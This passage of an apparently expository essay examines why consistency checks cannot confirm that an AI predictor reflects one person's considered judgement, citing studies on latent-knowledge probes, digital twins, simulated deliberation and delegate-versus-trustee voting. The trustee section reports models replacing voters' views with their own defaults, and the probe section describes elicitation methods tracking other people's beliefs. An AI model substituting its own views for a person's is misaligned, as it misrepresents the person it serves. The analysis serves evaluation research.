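because every plan that was possible with less capacity is still possible with more. If a machine-written model reports a lower profit after the capacity rises, it is certainly wrong. Li and Hai built a set of such tests and ran it on 326 correct models. It raised no false alarms. An earlier method, which raises the alarm when an extreme change in a number hardly affects the result, wrongly flagged 54.9% of the same models. A correct model often doesn't react, for example when the company has more drivers than it needs.

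They then planted errors in the correct models. In one condition, the tests could use a separate, correct statement of the problem's structure. In the other, the tests had to take most of that structure from the model being tested.

| Planted error | Caught with a separate statement | Caught without one |
|---|---|---|
| Maximising instead of minimising, or the reverse | 100% | 100% |
| Reversing a limit, such as "at least" for "at most" | 73.3% | 49.6% |
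| Leaving out a constraint | 42.9% | 0% |
| Multiplying one number by ten | 38.8% | 38.5% |
| Doubling the whole quantity to be maximised or minimised | 0% | 0% |
| Adding a constraint that never matters in the tests | 0% | 0% |

Li and Hai had proved in advance that their tests could never detect the last two errors. They had also proved that, without the separate statement, tests that change one number at a time can't detect a number that is ten times too large, because the result still moves in the right direction. The test that can expose this error swaps all the numbers for two interchangeable items, such as two types of van, and checks that the best result stays the same. Tests of direction also miss a number that the model doesn't use, because a result that doesn't change hasn't moved the wrong way. For the same reason, the ladders for Ana need a change that would alter her ranking.

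The zero for missing constraints matters most for Ana. Without a separate statement of the constraints, the tests take their list from the faulty model, so they miss whatever the model leaves out. Likewise, if the tester lists the relevant considerations from the predictor's own explanations, no test will cover any that the predictor overlooked. The list should come from Ana, the engineers' reports and people who disagree with her.

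Some undetectable errors in planning problems do no harm. For example, doubling the whole quantity to be minimised doesn't change which plan is best. Errors about Ana can do more harm, since doubling only the weight of cost could move the barriers from second place to seventh.

The guarantee against false alarms also depends on reading the roles correctly. When a language model extracted them from the text, the tests flagged 155 models that had given the expected result. Li and Hai found that 76.8% of these alarms came from extraction mistakes, such as treating the hours needed per item as a total requirement. Another 20.0% involved models with some other defect, and only 3.2% exposed a real breach of the stated role. A test of Ana's predictor similarly depends on a correct record of which differences matter to her.

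### How many tests are enough?

If violations occur at rate v, and the tests are independent, the chance of seeing at least one in n tests is

1 − (1 − v)ⁿ.

If 5% of pairs produce a violation, 20 tests have a 64% chance of finding one and 100 tests have a 99.4% chance. If only 1% do, 100 tests have a 63% chance. Finding rare but serious errors takes far more tests. Leela's rating moved by more than 0.5 in 0.09% of the rotated and reflected positions, so a tester would need about 3,300 random positions for a 95% chance of seeing one such change.

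The formula can also be used to estimate an upper limit on the violation rate when no violations are found. If 100 independent tests find none, the tester can say with 95% confidence that the true rate is below about 3%, because a 3% rate would produce this result only about 5% of the time (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). For n clean tests, the limit is about 3/n, so 300 clean tests lower it to about 1%.

This limit applies only to questions like those tested. Lee and colleagues chose their 218 dilemmas because simulated supporters of different moral theories disagreed about them. On these, the eight models answered no to both versions about 30% of the time on average, compared with about 12% on a random sample of the rejected dilemmas. Fluri and colleagues found up to nine times as many serious chess errors when they searched for troublesome positions as when they picked positions at random. A random sample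 of the questions that the organisers will ask gives the best estimate of how often the predictor will contradict itself. A deliberate search is better for finding out how it can fail, but the failure rate in such a search is a poor guide to the rate in ordinary use.

The tests must also be independent, and paraphrases of one question are not. If the predictor is certain that Ana prefers the clinic to the bus, it will probably give the same answer to all five paraphrases. If it is undecided, several of them may flip. The second paraphrase therefore adds less information than a new question would. For m questions with k paraphrases each, statisticians estimate the equivalent number of independent tests as

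mk / (1 + (k − 1)ρ),

where ρ measures how similar the results are within one question, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (always the same). With 20 questions and five paraphrases each, the tester has 100 pairs. If ρ is 0.5, they are worth about 33 independent tests, and a clean result limits the violation rate to about 9% instead of 3%. If ρ is 1, they are worth only 20, and the limit is about 14%.

Huang applied this caution to the 1.35 million conversations about moral dilemmas. No comparison used more than 18 dilemmas, so Huang calculated the margins of error as if there were at most 18 independent observations. With so many conversations, Huang could measure each model's answers to those dilemmas very precisely, but could learn little about how it would answer others.

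Answers to different questions can also share an error. Ana's ten proposals give 45 comparisons, nine of which involve the flood barriers. If the predictor is wrong about what the barriers do, all nine answers may be wrong in the same way. Comparisons involving new proposals would add more evidence than further paraphrases of the existing 45.

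## How can fully coherent predictions still be wrong about the person?

A predictor can answer the 45 questions about pairs of Ana's proposals in 2⁴⁵ ways, or about 35 trillion. Only 3,628,800 of these sets of answers are transitive, one for each possible ranking. But if Ana's considered judgement is a strict ranking, only one of those sets matches it.

We can measure what the check contributes in *bits*. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Picking one pattern out of 2⁴⁵ takes 45 bits, and picking one ranking out of 3,628,800 takes

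log₂(3,628,800) ≈ 21.8 bits.

Transitivity therefore supplies about 23 of the 45 bits, and the other 22 must come from Ana or from evidence about her. Twenty-two well-chosen pairwise comparisons by Ana would always be enough to find her ranking, and no method could guarantee finding it with fewer.

Suppose a predictor picks one of the 3,628,800 possible rankings of ten proposals at random. Its predictions never form a cycle, yet on average it gets 22.5 of the 45 comparisons right, the same as tossing a coin for each pair. Its score also varies more, typically between 17 and 28, compared with 19 to 26 for coin tosses, because misplacing one proposal can make several comparisons wrong at once. Real predictors don't choose rankings at random, so their coherence may still be a sign of accuracy, but that depends on what made their predictions coherent.

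### Another person's judgements pass the same checks

The same problem affects every check that compares predictions only with each other. Write J(x) for Ana's considered judgement on question x, and K(x) for that of a neighbour who disagrees with her but is just as consistent. Each check has the form

R(x₁, …, xₙ) ⇒ S(F(x₁), …, F(xₙ)),

where F(x) is the predictor's answer. The argument has four steps:

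1. R is a relation among questions and S is a relation among answers. Neither mentions J.
2. Ana's judgements satisfy every check, so a predictor with F = J produces no violations.
3. The neighbour's judgements also satisfy every check, so a predictor with F = K produces no violations either.
4. The tester sees the same clean result in both cases and can't use it to work out which predictor has Ana's judgements.

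Step 3 is not true of every neighbour, because the tester chose the pairs of wordings with Ana's help. If Ana said that the clinic's sponsor makes no difference to her, a neighbour who cares about the sponsor will make judgements that fail a check hers pass. Her locked answers therefore rule out some other people, but that information came from Ana, not from the predictions. A neighbour who ignores the same details as Ana but wants different things for the city still passes.

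The argument also works without a real neighbour, if we reverse Ana's own ranking. In the reversed ranking, x ≻′ y means that Ana ranks y above x. If x ≻′ y and y ≻′ z, then she ranks z above y and y above x. She must therefore rank z above x, so x ≻′ z. The reversed ranking is transitive, and it treats two wordings alike whenever hers does. It passes every framing, paraphrase and transitivity check but gets all 45 comparisons wrong.

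A ladder can detect a predictor that reverses all of Ana's preferences. She has said that protecting more homes is better, and this predictor would rank the barriers lower as they protected more homes. But a ladder would not detect a predictor that reverses her order of the ten proposals as they stand and still ranks each one higher when it improves.

Such errors occur in practice. In *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (2026), a study of two families of leading models on financial questions, 60% of the wrong answers were highly consistent across altered versions of the question.

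### Good reasons for the wrong ranking

Asking for reasons doesn't solve the problem if the tester only compares the predictor's reasons with its own verdicts. A predictor that wrongly assumes Ana puts health first can rank the clinic first because longer hours would help patients, and rank it lower when fewer patients would benefit. The predictor passes this check because its reasons do lead to its verdicts, even though they aren't Ana's reasons.

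If the neighbour's ranking and reasons are presented as predictions of Ana's, they will pass any test of whether the reasons and verdicts agree, because his reasons fit his verdicts. Comparing his reasons with the ones Ana gives could expose the substitution, because that comparison uses something she said. It may still fail if the neighbour mentions the same considerations but weighs them differently.

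A predictor could also pass the checks without weighing anything. *Validity Without Ground Truth* (2026) applies tests from economists' surveys of what people would pay for something to language models, and points out that a model could pass by using a rule of thumb, such as a fixed share of income, reduced with distance. A predictor that ranked Ana's proposals by cost alone would also be consistent, and could explain every choice.

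### Searching for beliefs inside a language model

Researchers ran into the same difficulty when they tried to find out what a language model represents as true, which may differ from what it writes. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, looked for these representations in a model's *activations*, the numbers it computes internally while processing text. They gave models pairs of statements such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No", then trained a *probe*, a small program that uses the activations to estimate the probability that a statement is true.

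Nobody told the probe which answers were right. Write x⁺ for the "yes" statement, x⁻ for the "no" statement and p for the probe's probability. The training tried to make the following quantity as small as possible, averaged over all the questions:

[p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}².

The first term penalises probabilities that don't add up to 1. On its own, it would allow the probe to assign 0.5 to everything, so the second term penalises pairs in which neither probability is close to 0.

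On ten datasets, the probes were right 71.2% of the time on average, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for probes trained on the correct answers. Burns and colleagues reasoned that truth has a special structure that few other features in a language model are likely to share.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that any yes-or-no feature of the questions has the required structure. Let h(q) be 1 if question q contains an even number of words and 0 if it contains an odd number. Now define a probe by p(x⁺) = h(q) and p(x⁻) = 1 − h(q). Putting these into the formula gives

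[h(q) − (1 − (1 − h(q)))]² + min{h(q), 1 − h(q)}² = 0 + 0.

A probe that only counts words therefore gets a perfect score. Farquhar and colleagues also proved, for a slightly corrected version of the formula, that anyone can alter an existing probe to give any set of yes-or-no answers without changing its score.

These theorems show that such probes exist, but not that training will find them, so Farquhar and colleagues also ran experiments. They randomly added either "Banana" or "Shed" to the end of each film review. Methods that had previously separated positive from negative reviews now did no better than chance, and often separated the reviews by the added word instead. In another experiment, they inserted a sentence about whether a character called Alice thought the review was positive. The methods then predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's tone. Farquhar and colleagues caution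 that the probes may have detected only whether two words in the text matched.

These models are old, but Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, found the same weakness in a wider range of methods. They used political statements that a fact-checking website had reviewed. When they asked for the factually correct ones, nearly every method still sorted the statements by political leaning.

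A predictor asked about Ana could make a similar mistake by giving the views of a typical retired nurse. Those views form a coherent set, and a language model has probably read far more about nurses than about Ana.

### Separating what someone values from how they err

Predicting considered judgement involves deciding which of a person's present choices are mistakes. Even complete knowledge of those choices doesn't settle this, as Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved. They describe a person with two components. A reward function R gives the value the person places on each outcome, and a *planner* p turns those values into behaviour, including any biases and errors. If π is the person's behaviour in every possible situation, then

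p(R) = π.

For any behaviour π and any reward function R, some planner p makes this equation true, because p can be the planner that ignores the person's values and always produces π. Ana's choices are therefore compatible with her valuing anything, if we allow her to be irrational enough.

There is also a version without such an odd planner. For any planner p, define its opposite, −p, as the planner that treats every reward function as if it were the negative of itself, so that −p(R) = p(−R). Then

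−p(−R) = p(R).

Someone with the opposite of Ana's values, who always pursues the opposite of what they value, behaves exactly as she does.

Nobody would seriously suggest this about Ana, but a milder version is realistic. Suppose that on the telephone she always picks the proposal with the highest total of value and bias. Here are two accounts of her choices:

| Proposal | Value (first account) | Bias (first account) | Value (second account) | Bias (second account) | Total (both accounts) |
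|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic | 7 | 0 | 4 | +3 | 7 |
| Flood barriers | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Night bus | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 |

In the first account, Ana has no biases. In the second, she overrates the clinic because it reminds her of her career. The totals are the same, so both accounts predict the same choices, with no framing effects or cycles. But if a week of study removed any biases and left her values unchanged, she would rank the clinic first under the first account and the barriers first under the second.

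The organisers could describe the clinic without mentioning nurses. Suppose its total then drops to 4. A supporter of the second account can say that the new description removed the bias. A supporter of the first can say that Ana values good working conditions for nurses, which the new description left out.

Armstrong and Mindermann give an example from poker. Alice has a strong hand, but Bob is playing very confidently, and she calls his bet instead of folding. She may want the money and think, based on the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may be attracted to Bob, want to flatter him by letting him win, and think, based on his confidence, that he will. In practice, we could watch her in other situations to find out which, such as when she knows Bob's cards, but Armstrong and Mindermann reply that we would be interpreting those situations with assumptions we already hold about people.

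The conclusion Ana would reach after a week of study is a form of behaviour, so anyone who knew what she would do in every situation would also know her considered judgement, without having to separate her values from her biases. The theorem therefore doesn't imply that her considered judgement is unknowable. It becomes a problem when a predictor has only her quick responses and must work out which of them she would change on reflection.

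### The objection in epistemology

According to *coherentism*, a belief is justified by how well it fits with a person's other beliefs. Moritz Schlick objected in 1934 that a consistent fairy tale would then be as acceptable as a history book. This is the *alternative-systems objection*: for any coherent set of beliefs, there are others that are just as coherent and contradict it.

Laurence BonJour's *The Structure of Empirical Knowledge* (1985) tried to answer the objection that coherent beliefs can still be false. BonJour required a system of beliefs to give weight to observations, meaning beliefs that arise spontaneously and not through inference, as when someone finds herself believing that there is a red book on the desk. New observations will keep contradicting a fairy tale, even if it is coherent today. BonJour argued that if a system takes in observations for a long time and stays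 coherent without constant repairs, the best explanation is that it is roughly true.

Critics doubted that coherence alone could explain how people know which beliefs they hold and which of those are observations. BonJour later gave up coherentism. His reply, if it succeeds, does so by adding input from the world. The equivalent for a predictor is to keep collecting answers from Ana and checking its predictions against them. Checking them against made-up quotations from her does not meet BonJour's requirement.

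A parallel objection concerns *reflective equilibrium*, the method John Rawls proposed for moral thinking. A person compares her general principles with her judgements about particular cases, and revises both until they fit. Someone who starts with terrible judgements may end with a consistent and terrible moral outlook. Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath (2010) imagine a person who sincerely starts from the judgement that people must occasionally kill at random, and nothing in the method guarantees that she will drop it. Norman Daniels recommends a wider equilibrium that also includes theories about matters such as human nature and society. This gives the person more reasons to revise her views, but critics can raise the same objection to the larger set of views.

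The objection takes a different form for a predictor, which has to reproduce Ana's conclusions even if they are mistaken. But it has to start with her judgements. If it starts with a typical nurse's judgements and makes them consistent, it predicts a typical nurse's considered judgement, which may differ from Ana's.

### Would more questions help?

More questions make it harder to pass by luck, but they also increase the number of coherent ways to be wrong. For different numbers of proposals, the figures are:

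| Proposals | Pairs, and so bits in total | Bits from transitivity | Bits needed from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 0.4 | 2.6 |
| 5 | 10 | 3.1 | 6.9 |
| 10 | 45 | 23.2 | 21.8 |
| 20 | 190 | 128.9 | 61.1 |

Transitivity supplies more than two-thirds of the information for 20 proposals, compared with about half for ten, but the amount that must come from elsewhere is nearly three times as large. Asking the 45 questions about ten proposals in more wordings doesn't reduce the amount needed from elsewhere, because predictions could follow any of the 3,628,800 possible rankings and still agree across wordings.

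### Would richer checks help?

A richer check can rule out some alternatives. The formula Burns and colleagues used separates statements into two groups but doesn't show which group is true. They suggested settling this with combined statements. If two statements from different groups are joined with "and", the result must be false, because only one of the two is true. The group that contains the combined statement is therefore the false one. This would rule out a probe that had every answer backwards, much as a ladder rules out a predictor that reverses all of Ana's preferences.

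A consistency check on conjunctions wouldn't rule out a probe that tracks Alice's opinions, because a sensible Alice also denies that two statements are both true when she thinks one of them is false. Farquhar and colleagues expect richer checks to eliminate silly features such as "Banana", but not the beliefs of other people, which satisfy the same rules as the model's own. They also doubt that anyone could list the remaining candidates and pick the right one, because representing the beliefs of many political groups, cultures and famous people helps a model predict text on the internet.

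For some types of question, mathematicians have worked out the most that richer checks can show. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) proposes testing language models with *representation theorems*, which prove that a set of answers satisfies certain rules if and only if some objective could have produced it. For example, Bruno de Finetti proved that stated probabilities fit some probability distribution if and only if no combination of bets at those odds loses money whatever happens.

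If a model's answers satisfy all the rules in such a theorem, no further test of those answers can show that the model is irrational. But the theorem doesn't restrict which objective produced the answers, and Andrews warns that the objective could be terrible. For 45 strict comparisons, transitivity is the only rule needed, since any set of answers without a cycle fits some ranking. Passing therefore shows only that somebody could consistently hold the views the predictor attributes to Ana.

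### Would it help to prefer the simplest explanation?

Scientists often choose between theories that fit the data equally well by preferring the simpler one. Armstrong and Mindermann show that this doesn't separate values from biases. They measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Any explanation of Ana's behaviour must contain enough information to reproduce that behaviour. These three contain almost nothing else:

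- She values nothing, and simply behaves as she does.
- She values each of her actions for its own sake, and always gets what she wants.
- She hates each of her actions, and always does what she hates most.

A realistic account also has to include which biases she has, how strong they are and when they operate, so it is probably longer. Armstrong and Mindermann argue informally that it is longer, but they don't prove it. They do prove that, in a reasonable programming language, an account with all the values reversed is about as simple as the original, because reversing both the values and the planner takes only a few extra instructions.

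Simplicity works better when it means being easy for a language model to predict. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) introduced *internal coherence maximization*, which searches for a set of answers that are logically consistent and that the model can easily predict from each other. *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment* (Mahbub, Pei and Feng, 2026) used it to infer the opinions of national and political groups, then gave those opinions to a chat model as examples and asked it to predict each group's answers to other questions. On a survey of 13 countries, the chat model was right 71.7% of the time, compared with 71.2% when the examples were real survey answers. When the examples were equally accurate but less coherent, it scored about eight percentage points lower, so coherence helped.

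Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026) explain in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* that the search gets the missing information from what the model has already learned from an enormous amount of human writing. Their mathematical guarantee is strongest when the model's expectations closely match the process that produced the right answers. Preferring predictable answers should therefore help with somebody whose opinions are typical. But if Ana disagrees with most retired nurses about the clinic, this preference could replace her view with theirs.

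Mahbub and colleagues took the three countries where the method did worst and set four of the inferred answers for each country to match the real survey. For Nigeria, accuracy on other questions rose by more than 30 percentage points, to 70%, while the coherence score fell. This was a small experiment on national opinion, but it is a clear case of outside information correcting predictions that were coherent but wrong.

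### Would it help to assume how people err?

The developer can decide which account of Ana's choices to accept by making an assumption about her mistakes. If people err only at random, her steady preference for the clinic reveals her values, and the first account in the table is right. If people overrate projects connected with their careers, the second account becomes more likely. Her choices fit both assumptions equally well.

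Armstrong and Mindermann call these *normative assumptions*, and think that people constantly rely on them to understand each other. One example in Gorman and Armstrong's *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (2022) is that somebody who is red in the face and shouting insults is probably angry and not enjoying it. Others are that moral values matter more than tastes, and that a person would want to be free of unconscious prejudices. Gorman and Armstrong doubt that anyone could write out the full list by hand.

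*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) analyses the models of choice that researchers most often use to infer values from behaviour. For each model, it works out how much uncertainty about the values remains and how far the person can depart from the model before the inference goes wrong. A developer can use these results to see how much an inference about Ana depends on the assumed model, but not whether that model is true of her.

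Some assumptions can be tested. Researchers could follow other retired nurses through real citizens' assemblies and record how their views of health projects change. The organisers could also ask Ana whether she thinks her career biases her. Armstrong and Mindermann warn that such self-assessments vary with culture, circumstances and how people ask, so her answer would be useful but not final. Evidence for one account over the other comes from people, not from the consistency of the predictions.

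### When the person has no settled view

Ana might have no settled view, though the argument so far has assumed that her considered judgement is a single ranking and that the predictor's only problem is not knowing which one. She may finish the week ranking the barriers above the clinic if the engineers speak first, and the reverse if the doctors do. Similarly, more than one set of answers can satisfy Christiano's equation R[J] = J.

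These situations look the same if the organisers ask only for the probability that Ana would rank the clinic above the barriers. A predictor that knows nothing about her might answer 50%, and so might one that has correctly worked out that she could go either way. It helps to ask for three probabilities:

| | Settled view: clinic above barriers | Settled view: barriers above clinic | No settled view |
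|---|---|---|---|
| The predictor doesn't know Ana's view | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| The predictor thinks Ana is undecided | 5% | 5% | 90% |

Both rows add up to 100%, so a consistency check can't show which is right, but the organisers should respond to them differently. If Ana has a settled view, more information about her should move the prediction towards one side. If she doesn't, more information should make the predictor more confident that she could go either way, and a single new answer from her may reflect only her mood that day.

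A predictor can also be too confident about questions that have no agreed answer. Canavan and colleagues mixed solutions to maths problems with political claims about what ought to happen. A good method would be confident about the maths and uncertain about the politics, but the methods they tested were about as confident about both. The study tested disputed claims rather than undecided people, and Ana may have firm opinions on claims that others dispute. But a predictor with this fault could easily attribute to her a firm view on a question she has never settled.

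Being undecided also changes what counts as an error. Suppose Ana has a firm order for the other nine proposals but could end the week with the barriers anywhere from second to seventh place. Six of the 3,628,800 possible rankings fit her equally well. Two predictors could pick different rankings from these six and neither would be wrong about the order, but a predictor that was 95% sure of any one of them would be wrong about how undecided Ana is.

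## Where do coherent errors come from in practice?

A real predictor is unlikely to reverse Ana's ranking, and more likely to give the organisers a sensible, stable answer based on something other than her judgement. Researchers have traced several sources of such answers, but they rarely ran consistency checks on the answers, so the claim that these would pass is partly an inference.

### The answer a model would give about anybody

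A *generic default* is the answer a model gives when it has no information about the particular person. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) tested how far personal data moves a model away from its default. They built digital twins of Americans who had answered more than 500 questions about their background, personality, reasoning and economic preferences. They then ran 19 new studies, with outcomes registered in advance, on topics from hiring algorithms to luxury goods. The 1,784 participants and their twins answered the same questions, which gave 164 outcomes to compare.

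If a person answers h, the twin answers t and the scale has range r, the twin's accuracy is

1 − |h − t| / r.

If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and their twin answers 6, the twin therefore scores 0.833. For each question, the team also calculated the correlation across people between the humans' answers and their twins' answers.

| What the model knew about the person | Accuracy | Correlation |
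|---|---|---|
| More than 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Random answers, with no model | 0.629 | 0.001 |

The full data raised accuracy by only 0.014 over the default, and the difference between full data and demographic facts could be due to chance. The correlation with no personal data is above zero because participants sometimes saw different versions of a question. On average, the twins' answers were 25.2% of the scale away from their own humans' answers, but only 17.5% away from the answers the model gave with no personal data.

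Peng and colleagues compare the default to a *prior*, what somebody expects before seeing any evidence. The evidence about each person moves the twin's answer in roughly the right direction, but not far enough. The twins' answers varied less than the humans' on 154 of the 164 outcomes. Jang and colleagues also found too little variation among simulated Koreans. When asked for their top two options on an environmental question, two real respondents of the same sex, age group, education and region picked the same pair 4–8% of the time, while two simulated citizens did so 46–47% of the time.

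Personal data helped more with putting people in the right order than with predicting their answers accurately. Peng and colleagues illustrate this with two people of similar backgrounds who rate their lack of control over their lives at 2 and 4 out of 7. Twins built from demographics might both say 3, while twins built from the full data might say 3 and 5. Each twin is off by one point, but only the second pair is in the right order. A predictor like this could correctly predict that Ana cares more about the clinic than her neighbour does, and still put the clinic in the wrong place in Ana's own ranking.

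Differing too little from one another was one of five distortions the study found in the twins. The twins also relied on demographic stereotypes, and their answers were closer to those of twins built from demographics alone (0.132) than to anything else the team compared them with. They were less accurate for people with less education, lower incomes or strong political views. Their answers expressed more trust in other people and in technology than the humans' did. They also showed too much knowledge and reasoning that was too good, like the answers of the twins that lacked common human biases. Stereotyping is the distortion most likely to affect predictions about Ana, because the views of a typical retired nurse are coherent too.

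A default can also look accurate if most people are close to it. Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, had four older models fill in a personality questionnaire as each of 125 Facebook users, based on the users' posts. On openness to experience, scored from 1 to 5, GPT-4 was off by 0.50 points on average when it answered one question at a time. Two much smaller models were off by only 0.47 without seeing any posts. GPT-4's error was also uneven, at about 0.2 for the most open quarter of users and 1.1 for the least open quarter. If Ana's views are unusual, a good average score is little evidence of how well the predictor does on her.

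The training that turns a language model into an assistant probably contributes to the problem. Developers first train the model to continue text that people have written, then train it further to follow instructions and give correct answers. In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) tested how well models predict the responses of 208,021 participants in psychology experiments. The further training made the predictions worse in almost every comparison. The loss was small, but its effect size grew from 0.02 to 0.16 over four generations of Qwen models. Adding facts about the participant, such as age, nationality and questionnaire results, hardly changed how well the models predicted individuals.

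Coherent errors may also come from limits in the data about a person. Peng and colleagues trained a conventional statistical program on up to 650 people's actual answers to each new question, together with their full data. The correlation between its predictions and other people's answers stayed below 0.29, so 500 answers about a person may not contain much information about the next one. They also tried newer language models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, but none beat GPT-4.1, whose best setting reached a correlation of 0.232.

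Predictions were better in a study that used other data. For *Synthetic Personalities*, Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026) built twins of 500 people from a long-running German household survey, using up to 766 answers per person to predict 183 others. Personal data raised the accuracy of one model, Qwen 3, by 10.8 percentage points, from about 65% to 76%, and the highest correlation in the study was 0.59. The 183 questions were a random sample from the same survey, and many concerned work, housing, income or migration. A person's other answers may nearly determine the answers to such questions, whereas the Columbia team asked about new subjects, which probably explains much of the difference. Similarly, if Ana often writes about the clinic, her letters might show where she would rank it, but leave the predictor to rely mostly on its default for the flood barriers.

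### Simulated reflection that follows the model

A developer might try to predict Ana's considered judgement by simulating the week of study. A model playing Ana would read the briefings, discuss them with simulated neighbours and give its ranking at the end. Jang and colleagues tested this approach on the 2017 Korean poll about whether to resume building the Shin-Kori 5 and 6 reactors. The real panel answered surveys before receiving any information, after presentations and study materials, and after a three-day session.

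Jang and colleagues based each of the 498 agents on a respondent to the survey from which the organisers had drawn the panel. They chose respondents to match the panel's mix of initial opinion, sex and age. Each agent received its respondent's age, sex, province, occupation and party, but not their opinion about the reactors. The agents picked a side, read a short summary of each side's case and picked again. They then debated in groups of six for three rounds and picked a last time. In a separate condition, each agent saw only its own earlier contributions, so it reasoned alone.

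The table gives the percentage in favour of resuming construction, among those who chose a side.

| | Before information | After information | After discussion | After reasoning alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real panel | 57.0 | 59.3 | 59.2 | – |
| GPT-6-sol | 47.0 | 41.0 | 44.2 | 45.8 |
| GPT-6-luna | 69.5 | 63.3 | 45.0 | 47.6 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 43.2 | 38.6 | 49.1 | 47.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1 | 28.7 | 34.0 | 30.6 | 27.9 |
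| Claude-Haiku-5.5 | 51.4 | 34.7 | 36.9 | 45.6 |
| Qwen-3.8-flash | 89.0 | 61.4 | 43.0 | 48.6 |

The three-day session barely changed the real panel's split, from 59.3% to 59.2%. All six models ended with a majority for halting construction. The panel's members may still have learned something, because the undecided share fell from 35.8% in the first survey to 3.3% in the last. People who made up their minds between those surveys divided in roughly the same proportions as those who had already decided.

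Agents that reasoned alone ended within 9 percentage points of those that held discussions, so most of the movement did not depend on hearing other agents. Where the agents ended also depended little on where they started. In separate debates on seven policy questions, Jang and colleagues set up groups of GPT-6-sol agents that all began on one side, all began on the other, or were evenly split. On six of the questions, all three types of group ended close together, usually on the side that most of the model's simulated citizens had chosen when asked privately.

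The agents were also strongly influenced by text labelled as their own. Jang and colleagues gave the reactor agents an argument against their position and varied only its label. With GPT-6-sol, 18% switched sides when the argument was attributed to another participant, 34% when it was attributed to an expert, 75% when it had no label and 93% when it was labelled as the agent's own last contribution. If a model's first few sentences about the barriers lean towards its default, the rest of Ana's simulated week may follow them.

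Telling agents which side their respondent had actually taken at the start brought the final results closer to the panel's, mostly because the agents stayed on that side. This preserves the person's initial response but doesn't simulate reflection. The problem wasn't visible in the quality of the discussions. In a comparison of GPT-6-sol debates on the policy questions, groups in which nobody changed sides scored at least as well as the others on giving reasons, showing respect and responding to earlier points.

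The study gave its agents thin profiles of only five facts. The real panel also heard experts and questioned them, while the agents read two summaries of about 340 Korean characters each. These summaries alone lowered support for resuming in five of the six models, so the case for halting may simply have been more persuasive. That difference can't explain the results of the policy debates, which used no summaries. Researchers also have no individual records from the panel's later surveys, so they could compare only group totals, and the study doesn't show whether any agent would have passed a consistency check.

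Suppose, however, that Ana's simulated week ends with the same ranking whether the clinic starts out ranked first or sixth. This might only show where the model's own reasoning tends to end up, but the developer could mistake it for Ana's settled considered judgement because further thinking no longer changes the answer.

### Predicting what would be good for the person

It is easy to confuse what Ana would conclude with what would be best for her. In *From Delegates to Trustees*, Fulay, Zhu and colleagues (2025) borrow a distinction from political theory between a *delegate*, who votes as the people they represent would vote, and a *trustee*, who votes for whatever they judge to be in those people's interests. The researchers had four models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet, vote in both roles for 100 invented American voters.

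As a delegate, the model predicted the voter's choice directly. As a trustee, it estimated how good a yes and a no would be for the voter, from 0 to 100, in the short term and in the long term. In the simpler of two versions, the value of each vote was

U = α · (short-term value) + (1 − α) · (long-term value),

and the prediction was the vote with the higher U. Suppose the model thinks that a yes to the night bus is worth 60 to Ana in the short term and 40 in the long term, and a no is worth 45 and 55. With α = 0.8, yes wins by 56 to 47. With α = 0.2, no wins by 53 to 44. The developer chooses α and the model supplies the other four numbers, so Ana's own opinion of the bus may have little influence on the result.

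To find each model's default, Fulay and colleagues asked for its position without describing any voter. On issues where experts disagree, such as the minimum wage and immigration, the trustee predictions agreed with that default more often when they gave most weight to the long term:

| Model | Delegate predictions matching the default | Long-term trustee predictions matching the default |
|---|---|---|
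| Claude Sonnet | 57% | 72% |
| Claude Haiku | 65% | 78% |
| GPT-4o | 63% | 83% |
| GPT-4o mini | 62% | 73% |

For example, average support for more immigration rose from 59% to 92%. The models' defaults were mostly liberal, so the change was greatest for Republican voters. Their predicted votes matched the default 19% of the time with delegates and 62% with trustees. For Democrats, the figure fell from 92% to 86%.

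The trustee predictions also moved towards the experts' positions on issues where experts largely agree. For example, predicted support for restricting carbon emissions rose from 75% to nearly 100%. This could be a good prediction of considered judgement, because somebody who spent a week reading the evidence might well adopt the experts' view. But the models' defaults matched the experts' positions on these issues, so the result doesn't show whether the shift came from the evidence or from the defaults. Where experts disagree, there is less reason to expect reflection to persuade a Republican of the model's position.

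GPT-4o wrote the voter profiles, so no real person's vote or considered judgement could settle the matter. The models were also estimating interests, not predicting what anyone would conclude. We can only infer that a predictor asked for considered judgement would make the same substitution, but the instructions could easily encourage it, for example by asking what Ana would want "in the long run".

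Consistency checks are poorly suited to catching this, because a ranking of the ten proposals by their total benefit to Ana contains no cycles, and the reasons given for it will all sound as if they are about her.

### Training a predictor to pass the checks

A developer who finds inconsistencies will want to train them away. Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning*, did this with models that played a patient, a student and a chat partner. Another language model scored each line for consistency with the character's written description and earlier lines, and these scores were the reward in training. Inconsistency fell by more than 55%.

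That is useful for training a chatbot therapist, which needs patients who don't recover after one kind sentence. But the standard was a written description, not a real person. If a digital twin of Ana were trained the same way, against a description that overstated the importance of her nursing career, the training would reward the twin for repeating that mistake in every answer.

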